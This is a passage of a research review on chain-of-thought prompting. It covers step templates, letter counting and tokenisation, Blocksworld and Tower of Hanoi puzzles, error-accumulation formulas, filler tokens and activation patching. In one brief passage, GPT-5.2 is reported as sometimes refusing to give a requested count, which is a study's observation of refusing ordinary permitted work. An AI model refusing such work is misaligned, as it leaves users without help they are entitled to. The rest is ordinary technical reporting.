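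| Average of all ten tasks | 74 | 74 | 81 | 90 |

Tree of Thoughts did not improve on generic prompting on average, though both papers describe both search methods, Tree of Thoughts and Graph of Thoughts, as improvements. Its score dropped sharply on stack manipulation (adding and removing items at one end of a list), which cancelled its gains elsewhere. It scored below generic prompting on four of the six tasks in the 2025 paper. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a tree helps little when a task has only one path to the solution. Graph of Thoughts did better, which they attribute to its ability to revisit earlier results.

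They attribute these gains to corrected calculations, not better templates. Accuracy alone can't confirm this, since a second attempt might also use a different template. Both search methods scored higher than specified steps on addition, though by only two or three problems out of 50. But they closed very little of the gap on multiplication, and they should have closed most of it if better search were enough.

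### Letters and tokens

These tasks all depend on individual letters or digits, but a tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, often merges several letters into one token. A model that receives "abba" as a single token has no direct access to its letters, so it can count the a's only if it has already learned how many that token contains. Zhang and colleagues therefore presented most inputs as lists, with each letter in its own quotation marks.

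In *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, Zhang, Cao and You (2024) asked GPT-4o mini to count the a's in random strings of a's and b's, varying only how they wrote the strings. With 10 to 20 letters and an instruction to keep a running count, the model got 45.7% right on plain strings, 58.4% with spaces between the letters, 55.4% with commas and 96.8% with every letter in quotation marks. On plain strings of 30 to 40 letters, it got 2.0% right with a running count and 6.4% when answering directly.

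Formatting also changes how much a good template is worth. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* includes generic prompting for the strings of 30 to 40 letters:

| How the letters appear | "Think step by step" | Running count | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated by spaces | 8.4% | 10.9% | 2.5 |
| Separated by commas | 24.0% | 28.1% | 4.1 |
| Each in quotation marks | 34.9% | 56.1% | 21.2 |

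Each row uses the same instruction to keep a count, but it helps substantially only when the model can reliably identify what it has to count. When the target was b and spaces separated the letters, the running count did slightly worse than generic prompting. The limit here is the information available in the input, since the steps can only select from that.

Accuracy also depends on which letter the model counts. In quoted strings of 80 to 100 letters, GPT-4o mini counted z correctly 61.6% of the time and e 51.9%. The researchers suspect that common letters carry more linguistic associations, which interfere with counting, but they didn't test this.

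Quotation marks are not the best format for every model. On the longer strings, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with commas than with quotation marks, scoring 91.4% against 87.3% for the letter a. Its steps were much longer with quotation marks, and the authors suspect that the extra text caused errors. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, which reasons before it answers, still got only 50% right on plain strings of 30 to 40 letters.

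The 2025 paper on prompt design includes its own tokenisation check, but the numbers are unreliable. It reports that lists lowered accuracy on reversal with generic prompting from 46.0% to 39.1%, which contradicts its claim that lists help. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* reports 70.0% for lists of random letters and 39.1% for ordinary words written as plain strings, so the 2025 paper probably took its 39.1% from the wrong column.

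### Newer models

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) is the closest repetition on a model newer than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It tested GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, with its internal reasoning switched off. The model had to decide whether a list of bits had more 1s than 0s (majority), whether two numbers in a list added up to a target in modular arithmetic (matching), and whether a route connected two points in a directed network (reachability). Inputs ranged from 5 to 101 items, with 500 problems for each task and size.

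Without written steps, accuracy fell to the level of guessing as the inputs grew. On matching and reachability, "think step by step" and a prompt that spelled out the algorithm both kept accuracy high. Spelling out the algorithm added little because GPT-5.2 often chose the intended procedure by itself when given the generic prompt. For matching, it worked out which partner each number needed and checked whether that partner was in the list. For reachability, it searched the network outwards from the starting point.

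Accuracy still depended on the length of the chain. When Tomlinson and colleagues limited the chain to 50 or 100 words, accuracy on the larger inputs recovered only partly, but with 200 words it was close to perfect. This agrees with their proof that, in an idealised model with limited information flow, the number of written tokens must grow at least in proportion to the size of the input on all three tasks.

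Neither prompt worked well on the majority task. When told to count the 1s one bit at a time, GPT-5.2 sometimes did so, but at other times it jumped straight to a total or refused to provide the count. The researchers think the refusals come from training or hidden instructions meant to keep the model's reasoning private. Their prompt asked for a "chain of thought" by name, and they had set the model to give brief replies, so a different request might have worked better. With internal reasoning switched on, GPT-5.2 was almost perfect on all three tasks. A template can only help if the model follows it, and GPT-5.2 apparently followed a suitable one only in its internal reasoning.

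*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison between writing the full state and writing only the answer. The models had to track four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps. An instruction and three worked examples showed them how to write the contents of every box after each swap. With 24 swaps, Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, got 99.7% right, and Google's Gemma 3 12B got 98.3%. When they could write only the answer, even these models did no better than chance with four or more swaps. Internal reasoning was turned off in the Qwen3 models.

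Smaller models gained much less from the same template. Qwen3-0.6B got 2.7% right after 24 swaps, below the 4.2% expected from guessing. The layout of the record may also matter. In an earlier pilot with five unlabelled boxes, small models got almost none of the steps right, so Xin labelled the boxes, used four instead of five, and had the models restate each swap. The experiment shows that a written state can be essential, but it includes no generic prompt, so it doesn't establish whether a user has to ask for one.

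Reasoning models leave even less room for improvement on easy problems. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) compared plain questions, generic prompting and dictated procedures on logic problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.7% with either a plain question or generic prompting, and 100% when the prompt dictated a procedure that works upwards from the given facts. The dictated procedure raised the average output from 214 tokens to 1,262. It also reduced the number of problems the model completed from 300 to 278, so the small gain in accuracy may partly reflect which problems remained.

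## Tests in which the model is handed the algorithm

A model that is given the steps still has to carry them out. If choosing the right steps were the main difficulty, supplying them should remove most errors. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell on longer lists even with a running count, which already suggested that execution matters too. Longer puzzles and calculations make it easier to distinguish errors in choosing steps from errors in carrying them out.

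### Blocksworld

In Blocksworld, a standard test for planning programs, the solver moves one block at a time to turn one arrangement of blocks into another. Putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up always works. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) wrote prompts with worked examples of this method, along with more general and more specific prompts. When they tested each prompt on the whole range of problems it was meant for, only the most specific prompts helped much. Accuracy also fell as the number of blocks grew.

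They then compared the prompts on 261 easy problems in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. The table below gives the percentage of problems solved with each prompt.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task alone | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Examples that justify each action and give the state before and after it | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
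| Examples of the universal method | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Examples of building a single stack | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

In Stechly and colleagues' tests, the universal method raised GPT-4's score to 51.3% and beat the most specific prompt on Claude 3 Opus. These results contradict their conclusion that only the most specific prompt came close to keeping the improvement. GPT-4 scored only 6.1% with general examples without explanations, so explaining the method made a large difference.

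The third row fits poorly with the selector theory. Its examples show the model how to write down the complete state after every action, which is the kind of record that should help if the theory is right, yet they hardly helped GPT-4 and lowered the scores of the other two models. Apparently the model must also be able to use such a record.

Even with the best prompt, GPT-4 got four in ten answers wrong. Stechly and colleagues attribute this to a failure to learn the algorithm from the examples, not to a build-up of small mistakes. Their evidence comes from a separate test on nested expressions such as 3/(9 − (5 + 1)), in which every intermediate result is a single digit. Only 118 different calculations can occur as steps, and all five models they tested answered every one correctly, but accuracy still fell on long expressions.

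A test of isolated sums doesn't rule out mistakes in execution, because it doesn't check whether the model can find the innermost bracket in a long expression and copy everything else correctly. The models were also learning the procedure from examples, so it is hard to tell whether they had understood it.

### Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi as pseudocode in the prompt. In this puzzle, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length. The supplied algorithm is the textbook one: move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk to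 the target, then move the n − 1 disks on top of it.

Accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves, and it collapsed at about the same point when the model was given the algorithm. The researchers found this surprising because working out a solution should take much more computation than following a given algorithm.

They got the same result on Checker Jumping, a puzzle in which n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty cell must swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over a checker of the other colour. But the pseudocode for this puzzle describes a backtracking search, which tries legal moves one after another and backs out of dead ends. The model still has to find the solution, so this experiment doesn't show what happens when a prompt removes the need to choose moves.

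The Tower of Hanoi algorithm does remove that need, but the models probably knew it already. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that the models followed the correct plan for many moves before they went wrong. Supplying a plan can't improve a choice the model already makes correctly. The result is good evidence that choosing the algorithm wasn't the main difficulty in this puzzle, but the choice may still matter elsewhere.

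The pseudocode also isn't a full step template. The required answer was a list of moves, each naming a disk and two pegs but not the positions of the other disks. The models were told to keep track of the top disk on each peg, but they weren't told to write it down.

### Were the answers too long?

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the experiment measured answer length rather than reasoning ability. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit fits the full solution only up to 12 or 13 disks. He acknowledged that most models failed before nine disks, and suggested that they were choosing to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

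Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They did this very accurately in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. This supports the view that the models knew the algorithm, but it is little evidence of whether they could carry it out, because a computer running the program would make the moves.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move came far too early for a length limit to explain. With eight disks, the error came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten, it usually came within the first 100 or so of 1,023.

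A small error rate could explain early mistakes. A model with a 1% chance of error on each move would finish without a mistake 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a steady error rate can look like a sudden collapse.

The actual decline was steeper than this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks. It got past move 100 with ten disks but sometimes failed before move 50 with 12, so the error rate per move must have been higher in larger puzzles. Randomness in token selection isn't the main cause. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles with that randomness and none without it.

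### One move at a time

Another way to test the length explanation is to ask for only part of the solution at a time. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro produce a few moves per prompt and started each new prompt from the position it had reached. With ten trials per size, it still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model in dialogue did worse, beginning to struggle at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

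*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) went further by showing the model the resulting position after every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 then started failing at fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and they often got stuck in loops. These were single runs, so the exact disk counts aren't reliable. Still, if keeping track of the state were the main problem, being given an accurate record of it should have helped a lot.

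Neither team reports telling the models how to choose a move. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) did, and got much better results. They made a fresh call to the model for each step, gave it only the strategy and the current position, and asked for one move and the resulting position. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of no more than 8% on any step. Voting can reduce such errors. If attempts fail independently 8% of the time, a majority of five will be wrong only about 0.5% of the time. Pushkin and Abbé credit Meyerson and colleagues' *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) with a breakthrough on the puzzle using a similar combination of single steps and voting.

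Supplying a strategy along with a fresh start therefore seems to help more than a fresh start alone, although the studies used different models. This difference also suggests that choosing a move can be difficult even when the algorithm is well known. A model that starts in the middle of a solution has to work out which part of the recursive procedure it has reached.

### Choosing a move and carrying it out

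Checker Jumping was harder, even though Pushkin and Abbé replaced the backtracking search with a strategy that finds a good move without trial and error. With 11 checkers of each colour, o4-mini solved 14% of puzzles one step at a time and 76% with voting. With 12, it solved 16% with voting and none without.

The errors were concentrated on a few steps, where o4-mini was wrong more than half the time. Voting doesn't help much with such a step, since most of the votes go to the same wrong answer. Different models had trouble with different steps, so the difficulty doesn't come from the puzzle alone.

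Pushkin and Abbé then tested the two parts of a step separately. They asked o4-mini either to choose a move or to write the board that results from a given move, and took a vote over 32 attempts. Its accuracy on full steps was close to its accuracy at updating the board, so choosing the move did not limit its accuracy. o4-mini typically left one R out of a long run of R's, while GPT-5.2 more often added a B.

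This test separates choosing from executing more clearly than any other in these studies, and it exposes a gap in the selector theory. The written board contains everything needed for the next move, and the prompt explains how to use it, but the model fails to copy the board correctly. In the Tower of Hanoi each disk has its own number, and the researchers suspect that numbering the checkers or the cells would make the board easier to copy too, though they haven't tested this. If they are right, two records with the same information could differ greatly in how reliably a model can write them.

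Their own method had the model write eight steps ahead whenever its single-step answers disagreed, then took a vote among these longer attempts. This raised o4-mini's success rate from 16% to 56% on puzzles with 12 checkers of each colour, and it solved 76% of puzzles with 13. With 13, the method used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 460,000 for single steps without voting. Part of the gain comes from giving the model more context, so limiting each prompt to the current state can remove information the model uses to correct itself, even when that state is sufficient in principle.

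### A running total with nothing left to choose

Sinha and colleagues used a simpler task in which the prompt supplies both the plan and the facts. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns five-letter words whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model needs only the total and the next number for each step, so the template is ideal according to the selector theory.

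All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they wrote only the new total, without any reasoning, even Qwen3-32B had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models got through more turns before making a mistake, although the task required no extra knowledge.

The error rate also rose as the conversation went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written, and varied how many were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when every earlier answer was correct, so length alone lowers accuracy. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors, so the text that carries the state forward can also lead to new mistakes. Wrong totals carried over from earlier turns don't fully explain this drop, because the researchers checked each update against the total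 the model had started from.

Reasoning models didn't show this sensitivity to earlier mistakes, and they could carry out many more steps in a single turn. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete even four steps. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, completed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 over 2,100. Written reasoning helps a great deal even when the prompt already specifies what to do. This is consistent with the argument about serial computation in transformers, and template selection isn't needed to explain it.

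Long tasks also magnify small differences in reliability. If each step succeeds with probability p and the model never corrects itself, it has a 50% chance of completing about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. On a long task, a prompt that makes execution slightly more reliable could therefore help more than one that improves the plan.

### A formula for accumulating errors

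Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tried to predict how accuracy falls with task length. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. Several of the prompts supplied an algorithm. For the Tower of Hanoi, the model had to write the first c moves with ten disks, and the prompt gave a rule for finding each move. The position of the last 1 in the move number's binary form, counting from the right, shows which disk to move, and each disk visits the pegs in a fixed order. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, so it moves the third-smallest disk. Accuracy still fell as c grew.

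They attribute this to slight inaccuracies in attention. At each step the model should attend to a few relevant tokens, but it also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. In a long sequence of similar tokens, such as digits, these small errors can add up until the model writes the wrong token.

To turn this into a formula, they consider the largest error that occurs while the model writes an answer. They assume that it has q independent components, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²c^(2α), where c is the length of the task. The answer is correct if the squared size of this error stays below a threshold τ². The probability of that is

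a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc^(2α))) / Γ(q/2)

where a is the accuracy and r = qσ²/τ². The function γ(x, y) is the integral of t^(x−1)e^(−t) from 0 to y, and Γ(x) is the same integral taken to infinity. The quantity rc^(2α) is the average squared error divided by the threshold, so r measures how noisy the model is. The researchers interpret q as the number of directions in which a plausible error can occur. They set α to 1, which means that the errors mostly point the same way and add up in proportion to length. Independent errors would partly cancel, giving α = 1/2.

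With q = 2 and α = 1, the formula reduces to

a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

For r = 0.001, the table compares this with a constant error rate of 1.3% per step, chosen so that the two agree at a length of 30.

| Length c | Accumulating errors | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000002 |

When errors accumulate, accuracy barely changes on short tasks and then falls rapidly as tasks get longer. This pattern resembles the puzzle results more closely than the one a constant error rate produces. Raju and Netrapalli report that a constant rate fits their data poorly.

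On very long tasks, the decline slows down. When y is small, γ(x, y) is close to y^x/x, so accuracy is roughly proportional to (1/c^(2α))^(q/2), or c^(−αq). In the example this is c^(−2), so doubling the length from 100 to 200 cuts accuracy from about 0.10 to 0.025. The paper's main text gives the exponent as −2αq, which would mean a sixteenfold drop, but the derivation in its appendix agrees with −αq.

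### How well the formula explains the errors

The curve fits most of the data well, but not Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition, where accuracy varies erratically with the number of digits. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they specified a digit-by-digit method, the curve fitted. If they are right, the prompt solved a selection problem here by settling which method the model used, though they infer this from the shape of the curve, not from the model's written reasoning.

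Solving the formula for 50% accuracy with the fitted values of r and q gives a rough measure of how far each model gets.

| Task and prompt | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi with the binary rule | 37 moves | 69 moves | 130 moves |
| Addition, no method given | 19 digits | 20 digits | Formula fails |
| Addition, digit by digit | 36 digits | 27 digits | 46 digits |
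| Multiplication by 7,869, method given | 8 digits | 8 digits | 12 digits |

Addition is the only one of these tasks tested both with and without a specified method. Specifying the method nearly doubled the length that DeepSeek R1 could handle and increased it by about a third for Flash. So an explicit procedure can help a reasoning model even on a familiar task, but performance still declines at greater lengths.

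The good fit is weaker evidence for the proposed cause. The researchers didn't measure attention, and α = 1/2 fits the data about as well as α = 1. They prefer α = 1 because it gives smaller values of q, which they find easier to interpret. But in one task each item of the answer is either 1 or 2, so only one wrong value is possible, yet the fitted q is 11 for Flash and 14 for Pro. Other processes could produce a similar curve. The copying errors in Checker Jumping also involve many similar tokens, but they occurred in single steps with a fresh prompt, so they can't be caused by a build-up over the whole solution.

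### Labelling digits to reduce errors

If models make mistakes because they attend to the wrong digits, labelling the digits should help. Raju and Netrapalli tested this on multiplication. Their ordinary prompt already supplies a method, multiplying the larger number by each digit of the smaller one and adding the results. The new prompt treats each number as a polynomial, which labels every digit with its place.

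For 34 × 25, the model writes P0 = 4, P1 = 3, Q0 = 5 and Q1 = 2. It then multiplies the digits and adds the products whose labels have the same sum:

- R0 = 4 × 5 = 20
- R1 = 4 × 2 + 3 × 5 = 23
- R2 = 3 × 2 = 6

Carrying the tens turns 20, 23 and 6 into the digits 0, 5 and 8, which read backwards give 850.

With this prompt, Flash's fitted noise rate r fell from 0.0220 to 0.0038. By the same calculation as in the table, the length at which its accuracy dropped to 50% rose from about 8 digits to 17. Flash therefore did better than Pro did with the ordinary prompt, where Pro's noise rate was 0.0079 and its accuracy dropped to 50% at about 12 digits.

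Both prompts supply a correct algorithm and ask for intermediate results, so the gain doesn't come from a better plan. The gain supports the broader claim that what a model writes down affects its accuracy, but the selector theory doesn't describe this effect. The order of the digits already shows their places, so the labels add no information about the numbers and may just make the right digit easier to find.

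The experiment can't confirm this, because the new prompt also breaks the calculation into smaller pieces, puts each one on its own line, and tells the model to check carefully that it hasn't left out or repeated a digit. A fairer test would keep the polynomial method and the warnings and remove only the labels.

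## What the written tokens carry and what stays inside

The polynomial prompt changed several things at once, a weakness shared by most comparisons of prompts. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) separates three causes that such comparisons tend to mix: the content of the text, the hidden states that carry intermediate results, and the extra computation that comes with writing more. Wang favours the hidden states as the default explanation, while the selector theory gives the text a larger role. Researchers can test these causes separately by editing the text without changing its length, replacing it with meaningless tokens, or copying hidden states from one run to another.

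### Changing one number in a chain

If a chain of thought carries intermediate results forward, changing one of them should change whatever depends on it. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model. They fine-tuned it on long multiplication and on finding the path with the largest total through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. The best total for each cell depends on the best totals above it and to its left, so the chain of thought fills in a table cell by cell. When trained to answer multiplication questions directly, the model had difficulty once both numbers had three digits and failed completely on longer ones. With a chain of thought, it was almost always right.

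The researchers then replaced one intermediate number in each chain with a random one and let the model continue. For example, to multiply 8,493 by 7, the model starts with 3 × 7 = 21, writes the 1 and carries the 2. It then computes 9 × 7 + 2 = 65, which puts a 5 in the tens place, and the final product is 59,451. When the researchers changed the carried 2 to a 4, the second sum became 67 and the model's product became 59,471. The model used the changed number even though it could have recovered the right carry from the question, which was still in the prompt.

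This tests content more cleanly than comparing prompts does, because the chain has the same length and layout in both cases. Zhu and colleagues liken the tokens to variables in a computer program, which store values that later steps can use and a programmer can overwrite.

The likeness is weaker in multiplication, where the edits had the expected effect much less often than in the grid task. The most common reason was that the model had learned a shortcut. In one problem that included 7,967 × 1,000, changing a carry from 0 to 9 altered the next digit, but the model still wrote the original product. Multiplying by 1 only requires copying the other number, and the model apparently did that instead of collecting the digits it had just written. A chain can therefore contain a value that looks like part of the calculation but has no effect on the answer.

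To test how much of the text the model needed, Zhu and colleagues also removed every token except numbers and symbols, cutting words such as "carry", and trained the model on the shortened chains. It did about as well as before, and sometimes better. They then replaced the digits of each intermediate result with a single special token, whose vector has ten entries for each digit and uses a 1 to mark the digit's value. This made almost no difference in multiplication but lowered accuracy by 9% on four-by-five grids, where the tokens had to hold larger numbers. The values seem to matter more than the words around them, at least for a model trained on the format.

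The spacing of the records also mattered. In a five-by-five grid, the researchers merged neighbouring entries so that the chain recorded a three-by-three table. Getting from one record to the next then took up to three rounds of comparing and adding instead of one. The model could still work out values of one or two digits, but its accuracy on larger values fell almost to zero. This supports the narrower version of the selector theory, in which the text has to record results often enough. But the models in all these experiments learned a fixed template in training, so the results can't show how a general-purpose model uses steps it chose itself or took from a prompt.

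### Dots in place of steps

Text with no content can also raise accuracy. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a four-layer transformer to decide whether a list contains three items whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every digit position. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three items qualify because their first digits and their second digits each add up to 10. When the researchers put a row of dots between the question and the answer, the model got every answer right. Without the dots it did poorly, even after five times as many training steps. On an easier task that used pairs instead of triples but disguised the numbers until the end of the question, the model reached 94% accuracy with the dots.

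Dots help because each one is another position with its own hidden states. One layer can add a different pair of items at each dot, and the next layer can check whether a third item completes each pair. The model then only has to look for a dot where the check succeeded.

Filler tokens add room for parallel work without adding depth. The dots are the same whatever the model has computed, so they can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom one, as a written "29" does. Pfau and colleagues note that a transformer remains within TC0 even with a polynomial number of filler tokens. If the usual conjectures hold, filler can't replace a written record for tracking the order of books on a shelf through many rearrangements.

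To learn to use the dots, their model also needed training data that included chains of thought whose steps could all happen in parallel. Chains in which later steps depended on earlier results, as they do in most human reasoning, weren't enough. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, two commercial models from 2023, gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks.

Some larger models now benefit from filler without being trained to use it. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on four kinds of question. The models had to add a given number to a fact such as Mozart's age at death, add two facts such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, find a letter in the name of a city or element they first had to identify, or solve a chain of equations. Each question followed five examples that also contained filler. The table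 gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | DeepSeek V3, no filler | DeepSeek V3, filler | Kimi K2, no filler | Kimi K2, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54 | 72 | – | – |
| Two facts added together | 21.1 | 24.1 | 27.3 | 35.6 |
| Letter in an unnamed word | 61 | 70 | 69 | 75 |
| Chain of equations | 31.1 | 61.0 | 18.4 | 36.4 |

Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well on the first task, while numbers or letters in scrambled order scored roughly ten points lower. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected in a model whose tokens can attend only to earlier ones. The effect isn't universal among large models, since Qwen 3 480B improved by four points on the letter task and not at all on addition.

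Brauer and colleagues got Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, to write filler before its answer by giving it worked examples and telling it not to reason in words. It did so in 71% of attempts. In those, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% when it wrote 25 dots and to 45.8% when it counted to 25. Under the selector theory, "write 25 dots" is a step template that extracts no information from the hidden state, so it should do no better than a direct answer.

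### Reading the hidden work

Brauer and colleagues looked for the missing steps with the logit lens, which applies a model's final output stage to a hidden state from an earlier layer and lists the tokens that state would favour. When DeepSeek V3 added the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6), the lens would be expected to show 74 in the first few dots, 6 in later ones, and 80 in the last layers just before the answer. The questions the model got right followed this pattern. When it got the answer wrong, both numbers still appeared but their sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

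An observer may be able to read a number from a hidden state even if the model doesn't use it to answer. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the model's stored results for the dots from the first question into the second. With 100 dots, this moved the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th place among the tokens the model might write next, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The contents of the dots influence the answer but don't fully determine it, perhaps because the model can still attend to the second question itself.

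In the task with two facts and 50 dots, copying only the 12 positions where the lens could often read the first fact produced 93% of the effect of copying all the positions. Copying the other 41 had little effect. A similar transplant worked on the equations, where the model has to calculate the intermediate value and can't just recall it.

These results affect how to interpret comparisons between prompts, because a prompt that leads to longer steps also gives the model more positions to compute in. Accuracy may therefore rise even if the extra words are useless. The parity experiment with GPT-4o mini largely avoids this problem, but many of the other comparisons don't control for length.

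The extra computation that filler tokens allow doesn't explain everything that written steps do, because changing a written carry changes the answer even though the number of token positions stays the same. The tasks in the table are also short, with no more than a few values to compute. Both the content of the steps and the extra computation contribute, and how much each contributes depends on how many steps must happen in sequence.

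### Moving a hidden state into a direct answer

Activation patching is another way to find out what a chain of thought contains. Researchers save a hidden state from the chain in one run of a model, copy it into a second run and see how the output changes. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) applies this method to GSM8K, a benchmark of arithmetic word problems with 1,319 test questions.

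They ran each question twice, once with an instruction to reason step by step and once with an instruction to give only the final number. Then they copied the hidden state at one token of the chain of thought into the same layer of the answer-only run, at the last position of the prompt, and let the model continue from there. They repeated this for every token in the chain and about half the layers.

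Llama 3.1 8B answered 8.7% of the questions correctly without a chain of thought and 84.6% with one. At least one patch led to the right answer for all but six questions (99.5%). Qwen 2.5 7B's figures were 19.8%, 89.2% and 99.7%. Chains that ended in a wrong answer also yielded successful patches, but successful patches were much more common on average in chains that ended correctly.

To check whether the content of the states mattered, the researchers took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 questions and replaced each state with a random vector of the same length. Only 20.7% of the patches still worked, compared with 67.0% when the replacement was halfway in similarity between the original and a random vector. Disturbing the direct run can therefore explain about a fifth of these successes, and the rest depend on something in the original states.

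Success also varied with the token that supplied the state. The table shows the average percentage of patches that gave the right answer.

| Source of the hidden state | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs | 41.8 | 47.4 |
| People and things in the problem | 36.1 | 39.6 |
| Results of calculations | 19.2 | 11.9 |
| Numbers going into calculations | 13.2 | 11.5 |
| First quarter of the chain | 33.6 | 36.0 |
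| Last quarter of the chain | 22.0 | 23.2 |

Middle and late layers generally did better than early ones. The low scores for numbers are surprising if the point of a chain is to store intermediate results, because a state taken from a written result should then be among the most useful to transplant.

### A stored solution or a fresh attempt

The 99.5% figure is less impressive than it sounds because a question counts as a success if any one of its patches works. A Llama chain averages about 172 tokens, so with 16 layers there are about 2,750 patches per question. If each patch had a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, independently of the others, at least one would work on 94% of questions. The actual success rates were much higher, averaging 18% to 33% at individual layers, and these averages are better evidence than the 99.5% figure.

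A second problem also affects the averages. The instruction in the direct run suppresses written steps, and a patch may undo that instruction. The model could then solve the problem in text, using the question still in its prompt, even if the transplanted state doesn't contain the solution.

Differences in what the model wrote after a patch may explain a good part of the differences in accuracy between kinds of token. Llama got 62.5% of answers right when a patch made it write out full steps, 51.8% when it wrote mostly equations, and 10.8% when it gave only a final answer, barely above the 8.7% for an unpatched direct answer. States from verbs were the most likely to produce a full chain, while states from numbers led to a bare answer in 69% to 81% of cases. However, numbers did worse even when full steps followed.

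When the model had enough room to write, patches from the first quarter of the chain worked best, even though the model had had little chance to work anything out in text by then. A patch from one fixed place in that quarter was enough for 80% of questions, close to the 84.6% that Llama scored with an ordinary chain of thought. The best single place in any later quarter was enough for at most 24%. When the model had fewer than 25 tokens for its reply, patches from the last quarter worked best, because only states near the end of the chain could supply the answer itself.

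A patch can lead to a correct answer without retrieving anything from the failed chain. In one question, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas, and the model has to find the total. In the original chain, Llama wrote 145% as 0.145 and answered 229. After a patch from the word "find", it calculated 45% of 200 from scratch, got 290 pears, and answered 490. This looks like a second attempt at the problem, and with thousands of attempts per question, some will avoid the original mistake.

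The random vectors can't show whether the state carries a stored solution or just a tendency to write steps, since they would remove both. A more informative control would use a state from the chain of a different question. If that worked almost as well, the state would mostly be triggering the writing of steps.

Mehrafarin and Konstas came close to such a control in their November 2026 follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They patched states on 25 tasks and labelled each state by whether it led to the right answer. A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, could often distinguish successful states from unsuccessful ones. Given one of each from Llama, it ranked the successful state higher 84% of the time on average. Further checks showed that the probe wasn't relying only on the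 token's position in the chain.

For each question, they averaged the successful states to get c⁺ and the unsuccessful ones to get c⁻, and combined them into a direction:

d ∝ c⁺ − 0.5c⁻

They then turned the direct prompt's last hidden state to point along d, keeping its length the same. This change raised Llama's average accuracy from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for a chain of thought. The replies averaged 19 tokens instead of 197.

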